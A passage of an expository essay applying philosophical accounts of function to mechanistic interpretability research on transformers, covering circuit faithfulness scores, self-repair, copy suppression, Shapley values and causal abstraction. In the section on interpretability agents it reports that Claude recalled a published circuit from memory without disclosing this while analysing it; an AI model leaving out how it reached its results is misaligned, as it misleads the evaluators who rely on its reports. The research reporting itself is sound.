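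Craver's extra requirements are easier to meet in a transformer than in a brain. The order of a transformer's layers is part of its design, whereas anatomists had to discover which way the valves in veins open. Researchers can also remove an attention head and record its activity, which are among the kinds of experiments that Craver's work on mutual manipulability recommends. The least secure claim in the table is that the analysis is complete, and this weakness affects both accounts.

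### A score that depends on the ablation

The figure of 87 percent depends on how Wang and colleagues removed the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several reasonable ways and got scores ranging from below 0 to above 100 percent. A score below 0 means that the circuit's output favors the wrong name, and a score above 100 percent means that it favors the right name more strongly than the whole model's output does.

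Replacing activity with a recording from one other sentence gave lower scores than replacing it with an average. Scores also fell when Miller and colleagues stopped distinguishing between positions in the sentence, and rose when they cut individual connections instead of replacing whole heads. Wang and colleagues had specified which heads pass information to which, so cutting connections at particular positions is closest to their claim. But the typical score on this test was well over 100 percent.

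The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after computing percentages. In an invented example, the full model's logit differences for two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit recovers 100 percent. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave a lower score in their case. Individual sentences also vary widely, so the circuit can match the model well on average but badly on many particular sentences.

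Some of these choices change which behavior the circuit has to explain. Setting a head's activity to zero removes even the information that a name should come next, while replacing it with an average keeps that information. A circuit found by zeroing must therefore both make the model output a name and determine which one, whereas a circuit found by averaging only has to determine which one.

Miller and colleagues showed that whether a connection counts as part of a circuit can depend on the kind of ablation, meaning how researchers remove or replace its activity. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position in a string of letters, it computes the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about positions, which is the same for every string of the same length. Replacing its activity with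 a recording from another such string changes nothing, so by that test the connection is unnecessary, but setting it to zero destroys the information, so by that test it is part of the circuit. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues judged each method by the kind of ablation it used.

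Both accounts can accommodate this result, because they already define a component's function relative to something the whole system does. Someone using Cummins's formula should specify ψ precisely enough to show whether it includes deciding to output a name, and someone using Craver's account should specify the phenomenon that the mechanism produces just as precisely. But the order in which researchers take averages has nothing to do with what GPT-2 is doing, so a score that depends heavily on that order is a poor measure of how well anyone has explained the model.

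### Decompose, describe, validate

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for working out how a trained network computes as three steps. Researchers divide the network into parts, hypothesize what the parts do and how they interact, and test these hypotheses. If a hypothesis fails, they have to revise either their description of the parts or the way they divided the network. Wang and colleagues had followed much the same procedure, with attention heads as the parts.

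Researchers can also start from a concept and look for the parts that represent it, as biologists sometimes start from energy conversion. In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this with models that answer questions about images. They broke 1,409 questions into 5,744 steps and sorted these into eight functions, such as recognising colours and shapes, recalling facts and doing mathematics. For each head and function, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's activity whether the model is carrying out a step of that kind. In one model, fewer than 7 percent of heads had a probe that reached 90 percent accuracy for any function.

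The researchers then suppressed the 10 percent of attention heads that scored best for a function and compared the result with suppressing the same number of randomly chosen heads. On one measure, a small Qwen model scored about 90 percent on mathematical steps without the random heads but 0 percent without the selected ones. The difference was sometimes slight. On recognising objects and scenes, a small Gemma model scored 68 percent without the random heads and 63 percent without the selected ones.

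This is good evidence that the selected heads matter. Jiang and colleagues also found that suppressing the heads for one function harmed that function more than suppressing the heads for another did, so the suppression was not just damaging something that every task needs. But "mathematical reasoning" describes what the model does, not what any one head contributes. To assign a causal role function, researchers would have to find a simpler capacity for each head, such as moving a digit from one position to another, and show how these capacities combine to solve the problem. To assign a mechanistic role, they would also have to show which other heads supply each head's information and which use it.

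### Automated descriptions, and what to check them against

Finding such capacities by hand takes a long time, so researchers now use language models to describe them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys this work. In a method from 2023, GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses that description to predict the neuron's activity on other text. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 received descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

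Even a description with a perfect score would cover only when the neuron is active, which is half of an isolated description, and not how that activity affects the rest of the network. Feldhus and Kopf reported that nobody had yet automated the description of whole circuits in general.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of circuits that people had already found for six tasks. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, chose and ran about 14 experiments, such as activation patching, and revised its hypotheses based on the results. Another language model then judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones.

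The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its descriptions in a single pass. Haklay and colleagues concluded that checking either system against published answers had several problems.

The published answers may be wrong or too simple. Researchers had called head 2.6 in another model, Pythia-160M, a previous token head. When Haklay and colleagues examined it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time. An agent could lose marks for describing this head accurately.

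Comparing only the final answers also ignores how a system reached them. The agent often tested its ideas on new kinds of sentences, such as by checking whether a head that worked on sentences about giving also worked on "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". The simpler system could not run such tests, but it could still get the same score.

Finally, when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the classes and many of the individual heads, including 9.9, from memory. It did not mention that it remembered the circuit when it analysed it. To test how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into the experimental results. Its descriptions became much worse once noise made up more than about 70 percent of the mixture, so memory cannot account for all of its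 success, but it may have helped when there was less noise.

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that does not use published descriptions. If two heads do the same thing, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swapped the weights that determine where each head attends, separately swapped those that determine what it writes, and averaged the two effects. They then scored groups of heads from −1 to 1, with high scores for groups whose members were more interchangeable with each other than with heads outside the group. For the indirect object circuit, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average.

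Swapping parts is one of the experiments that Craver took from Wimsatt, and here it tests whether one head can replace another. It checks how the agent grouped the heads, but not how it described them. If the agent correctly grouped heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 but wrongly described them as detecting verbs, the group would get the same score.

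## 2022 to 2026: network parts with backups, several tasks or effects against the task

If two heads are interchangeable, removing one may change very little. In GPT-2 small, for example, the backup name movers copy names when the name movers are missing. Wang and colleagues suspected that these backups were produced by *dropout*, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them.

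### When other parts make up the loss

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's *direct effect* is what its output adds to the answer's logit while everything else stays fixed. Its *total effect* is how much the logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond.

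On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers may also depend on the missing output. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some layers of ordinary neurons, which normally lower the answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together offset about 70 percent of the drop in the logit.

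Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single heads, and on ordinary text. They measured it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct word's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model predicted a word better without the head.

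Some self-repair happens without another part taking over. Before a model computes its logits, it rescales its activity to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the total activity smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left, including whatever other heads added in favour of the same word. Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30 percent of self-repair to this. It would be strange to call the rescaling a backup for the head, because it amplifies whatever remains.

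They also asked whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. It can be important on both Cummins's and Craver's accounts. Head 9.9 copies the name in the intact model, and an explanation of how that model answers has to mention this, as with the left kidney. Self-repair only makes ablation worse evidence about the head. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by measuring the direct effect, as Wang and colleagues did with path patching.

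The backups are harder to describe because a backup name mover does little copying in these sentences while the name movers are working, whereas both kidneys filter blood all the time. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that this is partly because the weights make backup heads attend less to a name once a name mover has copied it.

By Cummins's formula, if an explanation of how the intact model reaches "Mary" does not cite a backup head, the head has no function relative to that explanation. It does have the function of copying names relative to the model's capacity to answer without its name movers. But nobody removes heads in ordinary use, so this capacity matters only in the laboratory, like the extreme muscle contractions that interested Bock and von Wahlert.

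Craver's account captures the difference between the two kinds of head better. They share a capacity but have different places in the mechanism, since the backups copy less when a name mover has already copied the name. When Rushing and Nanda fed the name movers' usual input directly into the backups, the backups began copying names. Both kinds of head seem to respond to the same cue. Rushing and Nanda also found backups copying names in more general text. So "backup" describes a head's role in one task, and the same head may have the main role in another.

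### Sharing the credit between two units

Removing parts one at a time can make a redundant part look useless. Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and its performance is 1, the maximum, with either or both units and 0 with neither. Removing only A or only B doesn't change performance, even though the network needs at least one of them.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the gains of a cooperative game, avoids this result. We imagine adding the units in every possible order and average what each one contributes when it joins. For two units,

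Shapley value of A = ½ [V(A) − V(neither)] + ½ [V(A and B) − V(B)]

In the example, this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½, and B gets ½ as well. The two values add up to the performance of the whole network.

But the Shapley value does not distinguish redundancy from other kinds of organisation.

| | Either unit is enough | Each unit supplies half | The network needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance with A alone | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
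| Performance with B alone | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Performance with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Craver would give A a different role in each column. The first column also covers a network in which A normally does everything and B acts only when A is missing. B would still get half the credit, though it contributes nothing while the network is intact. The Shapley value corrects a score that was wrongly zero, but understanding how the parts work together still requires the separate results it averages.

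In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer contains eight blocks called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to two of them. The 256 experts can be ordered in far too many ways to test them all, so they sampled 1,000 orders, which still took nearly nine days on one processor.

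They ranked the experts by their contribution to adding, subtracting and multiplying large numbers. They then removed experts and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The intact model solved about 65 percent of these.

| Experts removed | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| The lowest contributor | Rose slightly |
| The 5 lowest contributors | Fell by 4 percent on average |
| The 70 lowest contributors | Fell by 14 percent |
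| One high contributor | Fell about as much as without the 70 lowest |
| The 40 highest contributors | Fell to zero |

The ranking identified experts that matter for a related task. Dixit and colleagues suggest that the model can do without 70 experts partly because some of them are redundant. Another possible reason is that the routing network seldom selects those experts for arithmetic. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions cannot reveal redundancy and propose studying pairs of units.

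They also write that their method shows what each unit does but not how. By Cummins's standard, it doesn't show what each unit does either, because it specifies the containing system, the component and the capacity of the whole, but not the component's own capacity. Knowing that an expert contributes a great deal to multiplication, like knowing that an organ contributes a great deal to survival, tells researchers where to look for a function.

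### One head in two tasks

When one part serves several tasks, we have to decide whether it has one function or several. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The first is indirect object identification. In the second, called Colored Objects, a passage lists three objects with their colours and then asks for the colour of one.

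Merullo and colleagues took the most important heads for each task, 32 in all, and found that 25 of them, or 78 percent, were important for both. Most of the heads that copied the name in one task also copied the colour in the other, and the two tasks largely shared the heads that detect a repeated word. The tasks differed in how the model chose the word to copy. For names, inhibition heads, the counterparts of GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads, reduce the copying heads' attention to the repeated name. For colours, three "content gatherer" heads collect information about the object in the question and direct the copying heads towards its colour. When the researchers blocked these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random.

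On Cummins's account, strictly speaking, a copying head has one function relative to completing the sentence about names and another relative to answering the question about colours. But it exercises the same capacity in both tasks, raising the logit of the word it attends to. If we identify the function with that capacity, the head has one function that the model uses in both tasks. A head that does unrelated things is a different case. Sharkey and colleagues note that individual heads and neurons can respond to several kinds of feature, and such a part may have several capacities as well as several uses.

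On Craver's account, the head has two roles, because different heads influence its attention in the two tasks. We could instead give it a single role by taking a more general activity as the containing mechanism. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the circuit for names may be part of a more general circuit for selecting among alternatives in the text. The head's role in that more general activity would be to copy whichever alternative the earlier heads have selected.

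An experiment gives some support to this broader description. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6 percent of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to behave more as they do in the task with names, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent. The adjustment also affected later heads as expected from the circuit for names. Describing a head's role in one task thus helped the researchers predict what would happen in another, which would be surprising if the shared role existed only in their description.

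*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions against assuming that parts will, or won't, be reused in a new setting. Both of the tasks it compares end in a yes or no, so the parts they share might combine evidence or merely produce the answer. A similar but smaller doubt applies to the names and colours tasks, which both end with copying a word from the text but also share heads from earlier stages. Not all tasks overlap this much. Merullo and colleagues report that a known circuit for choosing a larger number has essentially no specific heads in common with the circuit for names in GPT-2 small.

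### A head that lowers the correct answer

GPT-2 small's negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, seem to work against the task, since they lower the logit of the correct name, "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads "hedge", making the model less confident so that its loss is lower when it is wrong.

McDougall and colleagues examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mostly does something more general, which they called *copy suppression*. It works in three steps:

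1. Earlier parts of the network predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, such as "war".

Much of the evidence came from the model's weights. For about 85 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when head 10.7 attends to a token, it lowers that token's logit more than nearly any other token's. For about 96 percent, when the model predicts a token at the current position, that prediction makes the head attend most strongly to the same token.

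To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from replacing the head's whole direct contribution by an average:

effect explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains / change when the whole contribution goes)

Copy suppression accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's effect. If replacing the head's whole contribution with its average changes the predictions by 100 units, keeping only copy suppression changes them by about 23. Nearly a quarter of the effect is therefore unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues do not say precisely when the head suppresses a word or how strongly. But they tested the head on ordinary text, whereas the evidence for most head functions comes from one kind of sentence.

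The same three steps occur in the sentence about Mary and John. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 attends to the earlier "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not enough to change the model's answer. The head also lowers the correct token's logit when a sequence of random tokens repeats. But on average over ordinary text, copy suppression improves the model's predictions.

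Described in isolation, head 10.7 attends to an earlier token that matches its query and lowers that token's logit. Described in context, it keeps the model from repeating words that earlier parts of the network have predicted too confidently in ordinary text, and it reduces the correct answer's lead in the task with names. Researchers named a kind of head "negative name mover", which is a contextual description from a single task.

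Head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium also lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, but in the task with names it attends to the second mention of the *wrong* name. Merullo and colleagues found that it contributed more than any other head to the correct name's lead. Heads 10.7 and 19.1 have similar capacities to lower logits but opposite effects on the same task, so someone who knew only what they write could not tell which one helps.

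Copy suppression also accounts for some self-repair. Suppose a name mover adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" and a negative head responds by subtracting 0.7. If researchers remove the name mover, the negative head has nothing to suppress, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. Calling these heads backups would be misleading, because they do not take over any copying.

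### Malfunction without a designer

Neither account implies that head 10.7 malfunctions when it lowers the correct answer. Cummins would give the head no function relative to the capacity to choose "Mary", because its activity does not help explain that choice. But an explanation of why the lead of "Mary" is 3.56 and no larger would cite the head. Relative to predicting ordinary text well, the head has the function of suppressing copied words, and it does so even in the sentence about Mary. Craver would compare the head's activity here with how it generally works, and by that standard it is working normally.

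The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium are a better candidate. With names, they turn the copying heads away from the wrong answer. With colours, they are active but spread their signal over all the colours without favouring the wrong ones. Replacing their activity with activity from another passage increased the correct colour's lead by 1 to 3 percent. By Craver's standard, we could say that they fail to play their usual role. But in the task with names, they rely on a repeated word to identify the wrong answer, and the wrong colours are not repeated in this way, so the heads may be operating outside the conditions in which they play that role. We call this a failure because we want the model to answer questions about colours, which is a reasonable standard for an engineer but does not come from the network itself.

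Training offers one possible standard that does not depend on what we want, because it keeps changes to the weights that reduce errors. On this view, a head's selected effect function is whatever reduced errors during training, and the head malfunctions when it fails to do this. One objection is that training adjusts a single network, whereas Neander's definition requires ancestors that passed on their genes, and Millikan's main condition requires copies of earlier things. Even if we loosened these definitions, we would still have to separate the effects that training favoured from by-products. Rushing and Nanda warn that self-repair may be a by-product, and McGrath and colleagues only conjecture that it helped during training, by protecting the network when an update happened to break a layer. Even for head 10.7, McDougall and colleagues separate what the head does from why it formed, and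 they consider three explanations for why it formed: it reduces overconfidence, it corrects crude copying by earlier heads, or it offsets a tendency to repeat the current word that arises when a model uses the same weights to read words and to predict them. These would be different functions on the selected effect view, and we cannot tell from present behaviour which is correct. Researchers could at least look for evidence in copies of a network saved at different stages of training, which biologists cannot do for hearts.

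### Classifying neurons by their weights

Researchers can describe some of what a part does without choosing a task or running the network at all. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified the neurons of 12 language models from their weights alone. In these models, a neuron has two sets of weights for reading the network's activity x and one for writing to it. It adds

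Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

to the activity. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the gate weights largely determine whether the neuron acts.

Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions of these sets of weights using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions, and −1 for opposite ones. They treated values between −0.5 and 0.5 as unrelated, which gave six classes.

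| Input weights compared with output weights | Gate also lines up with the output, in either direction | Gate is unrelated to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Suppose a certain direction in the activity means that the next word is probably "review". An enrichment neuron that detects this direction strengthens it, and a depletion neuron weakens it. A conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen it only when another direction indicates that a verb should come next. In all 12 models, enrichment was more common in the early and middle layers, while later layers tended towards depletion.

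These are isolated descriptions of what a neuron reads and writes. They apply to every task, so an unusual choice of sentences cannot distort them. Unlike a Shapley value, they also specify a capacity. But the label "enrichment" leaves out which direction the neuron strengthens and whether strengthening it helps the model, so it would not be enough for a causal role function in Cummins's sense.

A neuron's class also cannot show whether its effect lasts. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the activity in seven families of language models. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. Unrelated random outputs in a model with 4,096 numbers at each position would usually have a similarity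 within about 0.016 (1/√4096) of zero.

The reversals were strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which include many of the layers where Gerstner and Schütze found mostly enrichment. The two results need not conflict, because a neuron can strengthen one direction while its layer as a whole opposes part of the previous layer's output. So we cannot work out a layer's role by counting its neurons of each class.

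Patrawala and colleagues also changed how much of one layer's output reached the next. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added activity in the same direction, as a backup would. They caution that this compensation may have a separate cause, since removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. If both effects have the same cause, one mechanism could look like opposition in an intact network and like self-repair after an ablation.

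Patrawala and colleagues interpret the reversals as a process in which one layer promotes several possible tokens and the next suppresses the unsuitable ones. At the end of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might promote "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might suppress the first two. On this interpretation, the second layer's suppression would help the model reach the right answer. They did not test this interpretation. They also found no such pattern of reversals in GPT-2, so the interpretation does not explain why head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary".

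## 2024 to 2026: what counts as a part, and as organisation, in a trained network

The early layers of a language model can seem to build on earlier activity or to undo it, depending partly on whether we treat neurons or whole layers as the parts. This problem is less acute for hearts, because anatomists could separate the heart from the lungs long before they knew what the heart did. Engineers divide a transformer into layers, heads and neurons, but what the network learns may not match those divisions.

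The choice of parts matters more for Craver than for Cummins. On Cummins's account, a researcher can analyse a network's capacity into simpler capacities before knowing which parts have them. Craver's account requires the researcher to identify the parts and how they are organised, because it describes a part's function by its place in a mechanism.

### Neurons, heads and directions

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) compare the units researchers use to explain language models. The largest is a whole layer. Layers are easy to test because a model has few of them, but everything the model computes has to pass through each one. If researchers replace a layer's entire activity with its activity on a different text, the model gives the answer it would have given to that text, so the experiment doesn't show what the layer contributes.

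Neurons and attention heads are smaller, and researchers can list them all and test them one at a time. But most of them respond to several unrelated things, and a concept may be spread over many of them. Testing every possible group soon becomes impractical, since even 20 neurons form more than a million groups.

Researchers therefore also study directions, which are weighted sums of the activity of many neurons. In an invented example, a layer has two neurons with activities n₁ and n₂, and represents "this text is French" by the sum 0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂ and "this is a question" by −0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂.

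| Text | n₁ | n₂ | "French" | "Question" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French statement | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| English question | −4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| French question | −1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| French statement, with the first neuron set to zero | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Neither neuron represents only French or only questions. Ablating the first weakens the French signal and also creates a false sign of a question, so treating neurons as the parts would give a confusing result even in this simple system.

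There are infinitely many directions, so researchers usually have to train something extra to find useful ones. A common choice is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites another network's activity as a sum of directions, only a few of which are active at any time. Mueller and colleagues warn that such additions may not be faithful to the original model.

They conclude that the best unit depends on the goal. They suggest using directions to explain a behaviour without a hypothesis, and subspaces (sets of several directions) to test an existing one. Neurons, heads or layers may be enough for finding where to edit a model. This is sensible advice about where to start, but some divisions are still better than others. In the example, if later layers respond to the two sums, the two directions explain the layer better than the two neurons do, whatever the researcher's goal.

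### Place without space

Craver's account also requires spatial and temporal organisation. The physical location of a network's parts is irrelevant, because the same network can run on different chips. We can even reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the output, as long as each keeps its weights. The heart's position between the great vessels corresponds to a part's position in the wiring, meaning which parts it takes input from and which parts use its output.

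Timing is also simpler in a network, because only the order of the layers and of the words in the text matters. A network that runs ten times more slowly still gives the same answers, whereas a heart that beats at a tenth of the normal rate can't do its job. Order is still organisation in Craver's sense, since swapping two layers would usually change what the network does, but it leaves out the rates and durations that were so important to Harvey's argument.

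It is harder to say whether learned features count as parts. Mueller and colleagues describe a common picture of the transformer in which every head and every block of neurons adds its output to a shared running total that later parts read. On this picture, a feature is a pattern in what the parts pass to one another, so it is more like the voltage across a cell's membrane than the cell itself. Biologists include voltages in mechanisms by finding out which channels change the voltage and which respond to it. To give a feature a mechanistic role, researchers would likewise have to find the parts that write it and the parts that read it.

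### A workspace in the middle layers

A recent claim about Anthropic's Claude models concerns a unit of this kind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, uses an idea from theories of consciousness. People can describe, control and deliberately reason with a small part of what their brains do, while most processing is automatic (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). In the theory, a "global workspace" makes that small part available for all these uses.

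MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the method, called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes for a small change in each input. The lens measures how internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, to find concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". As an invented example, suppose that strengthening a pattern raises the logit of "Paris" by 0.9 in one context and not at all in two others. Its average effect is 0.3, so the pattern tends to make the model say "Paris" even though it has no effect in two of the three contexts. The researchers call the resulting set of patterns the J-space.

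Being poised to verbalise something is a disposition, which is what Cummins meant by a capacity. The word "workspace" adds a role, since it implies that other processes in the network use the same patterns for reasoning as well as for speaking. An average effect on the output would not establish this, because a pattern that only prepared the next word would also have such an effect. Craver's account would also require a location and connections. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers, which partly meets this requirement. Their commentary is not wholly independent, since they exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers while the work was still changing.

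McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, make a different claim about distributed units. They propose that networks combine each word's pattern with a pattern for its position in the sentence, then add the results. A network that only added the patterns for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" could not distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". In the simplest version of their proposal, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, the pair CA becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3), whereas plain addition gives 4 for both. In a real network, the axes are stretched and rotated, so nobody can read the letters off the numbers.

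They found that a formula of this kind closely approximated the activity of seven language models. When they edited the activity to move "clever" from the subject's position to the object's in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", a network behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is good evidence that the network uses the position pattern. The organisation here is within a single list of numbers and doesn't depend on where any component is in the wiring, so Craver's vocabulary of parts and places fits it awkwardly.

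### Matching an algorithm to a network

Many researchers use *causal abstraction* to test whether such units work as hypothesised. They write the hypothesis as an algorithm, match each of its variables to some part of the network's activity, and check whether changing one has the same effect as changing the other. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this method as a common language for the field.

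Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task presents two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm for inputs a₁ to a₄, each 0 or 1, is:

- B₁ records whether a₁ and a₂ are the same.
- B₂ records whether a₃ and a₄ are the same.
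- The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

A slightly simplified version of their hand-built network computes

h₁ = max(0, a₁ − a₂), h₂ = max(0, a₂ − a₁)

h₃ = max(0, a₃ − a₄), h₄ = max(0, a₄ − a₃)

y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|

and answers "yes" when y is 0. The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together correspond to B₁, with "same" when both are 0. To test it, we patch in the values of h₁ and h₂ from another input and see whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

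| Run | a₁a₂, a₃a₄ | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 11, 01 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | No |
| Other input | 01, 00 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | No |
| Original, with h₁ and h₂ from the other input | 11, 01 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Original, with only h₁ from the other input | 11, 01 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | No |

In the algorithm, changing B₁ to "different" makes both pairs different, so the network's answer should become "yes". It does when we swap h₁ and h₂ together. Swapping h₁ alone doesn't change the answer, so the hypothesis that h₁ alone corresponds to B₁ fails. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree, called interchange intervention accuracy.

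Trained networks are less tidy than this one. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier researchers could not match the algorithm to groups of neurons in a network that had learned the task. Geiger and colleagues found a match after rotating the activity, much as the French and question directions above are rotated relative to the two neurons.

Causal abstraction connects two tasks that Cummins distinguished in 1983. The algorithm analyses the capacity into simpler ones, and the matching shows what in the network has each of them. Causal abstraction also tests more than an ablation does, because it predicts the new answer and not merely that something will go wrong.

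### One small network, 45,543 interpretations

A test of this kind is useful only if wrong hypotheses usually fail it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned XOR, the rule "one or the other but not both".

They first looked for circuits by removing different combinations of parts and keeping what still computed XOR perfectly, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. When they instead started from two algorithms and searched for matching neurons, they found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some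 for each algorithm.

One of these algorithms checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. The other checks for "A without B" and "B without A" and accepts either. Claiming that a neuron detects "at least one" would therefore conflict with claiming that it detects "A without B", though both claims could pass.

Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are far simpler than language models, but they reasonably ask why the problem would disappear in larger networks.

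Some of these explanations may not compete. If 85 circuits can each compute XOR alone, the network may simply be highly redundant, with each circuit sufficient in the way that each kidney is. It would then be a mistake to call one of them *the* circuit. A gate label can also be ambiguous because it describes a neuron too coarsely. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. It looks like an OR gate if we separate 0 from the rest, and like an AND gate if we separate 2 from the rest. Described in isolation, the neuron adds its inputs, whichever label we prefer. To find its role, we would have to see which of the three levels the next neuron distinguishes.

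Cummins can't simply accept all 45,543 interpretations as different analyses, each with its own functions. His formula requires an analysis to explain the capacity adequately, and one that assigns a neuron a distinction the network never uses does not explain how this network computes XOR. But the formula gives no method for finding out which analyses are adequate. Craver's demand for connections would eliminate some candidates, though each of the 159 matches already specifies where every variable is and has passed every swap.

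### When the matching does the work

An algorithm is much easier to match to a network if researchers allow complicated translations between the two. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation only has to be reversible, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets some fairly weak conditions. The network must perform the task and be large enough for the algorithm to fit. Every layer must also preserve enough information to tell all the inputs apart and, for each output, have some possible state that leads to it.

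Roughly, the translation can identify the network's input from the layer's activity and then calculate the algorithm's variable itself. After the researcher swaps that variable, the translation produces whatever activity makes the later layers give the predicted answer. The test therefore succeeds whether or not any part of the network computed the variable.

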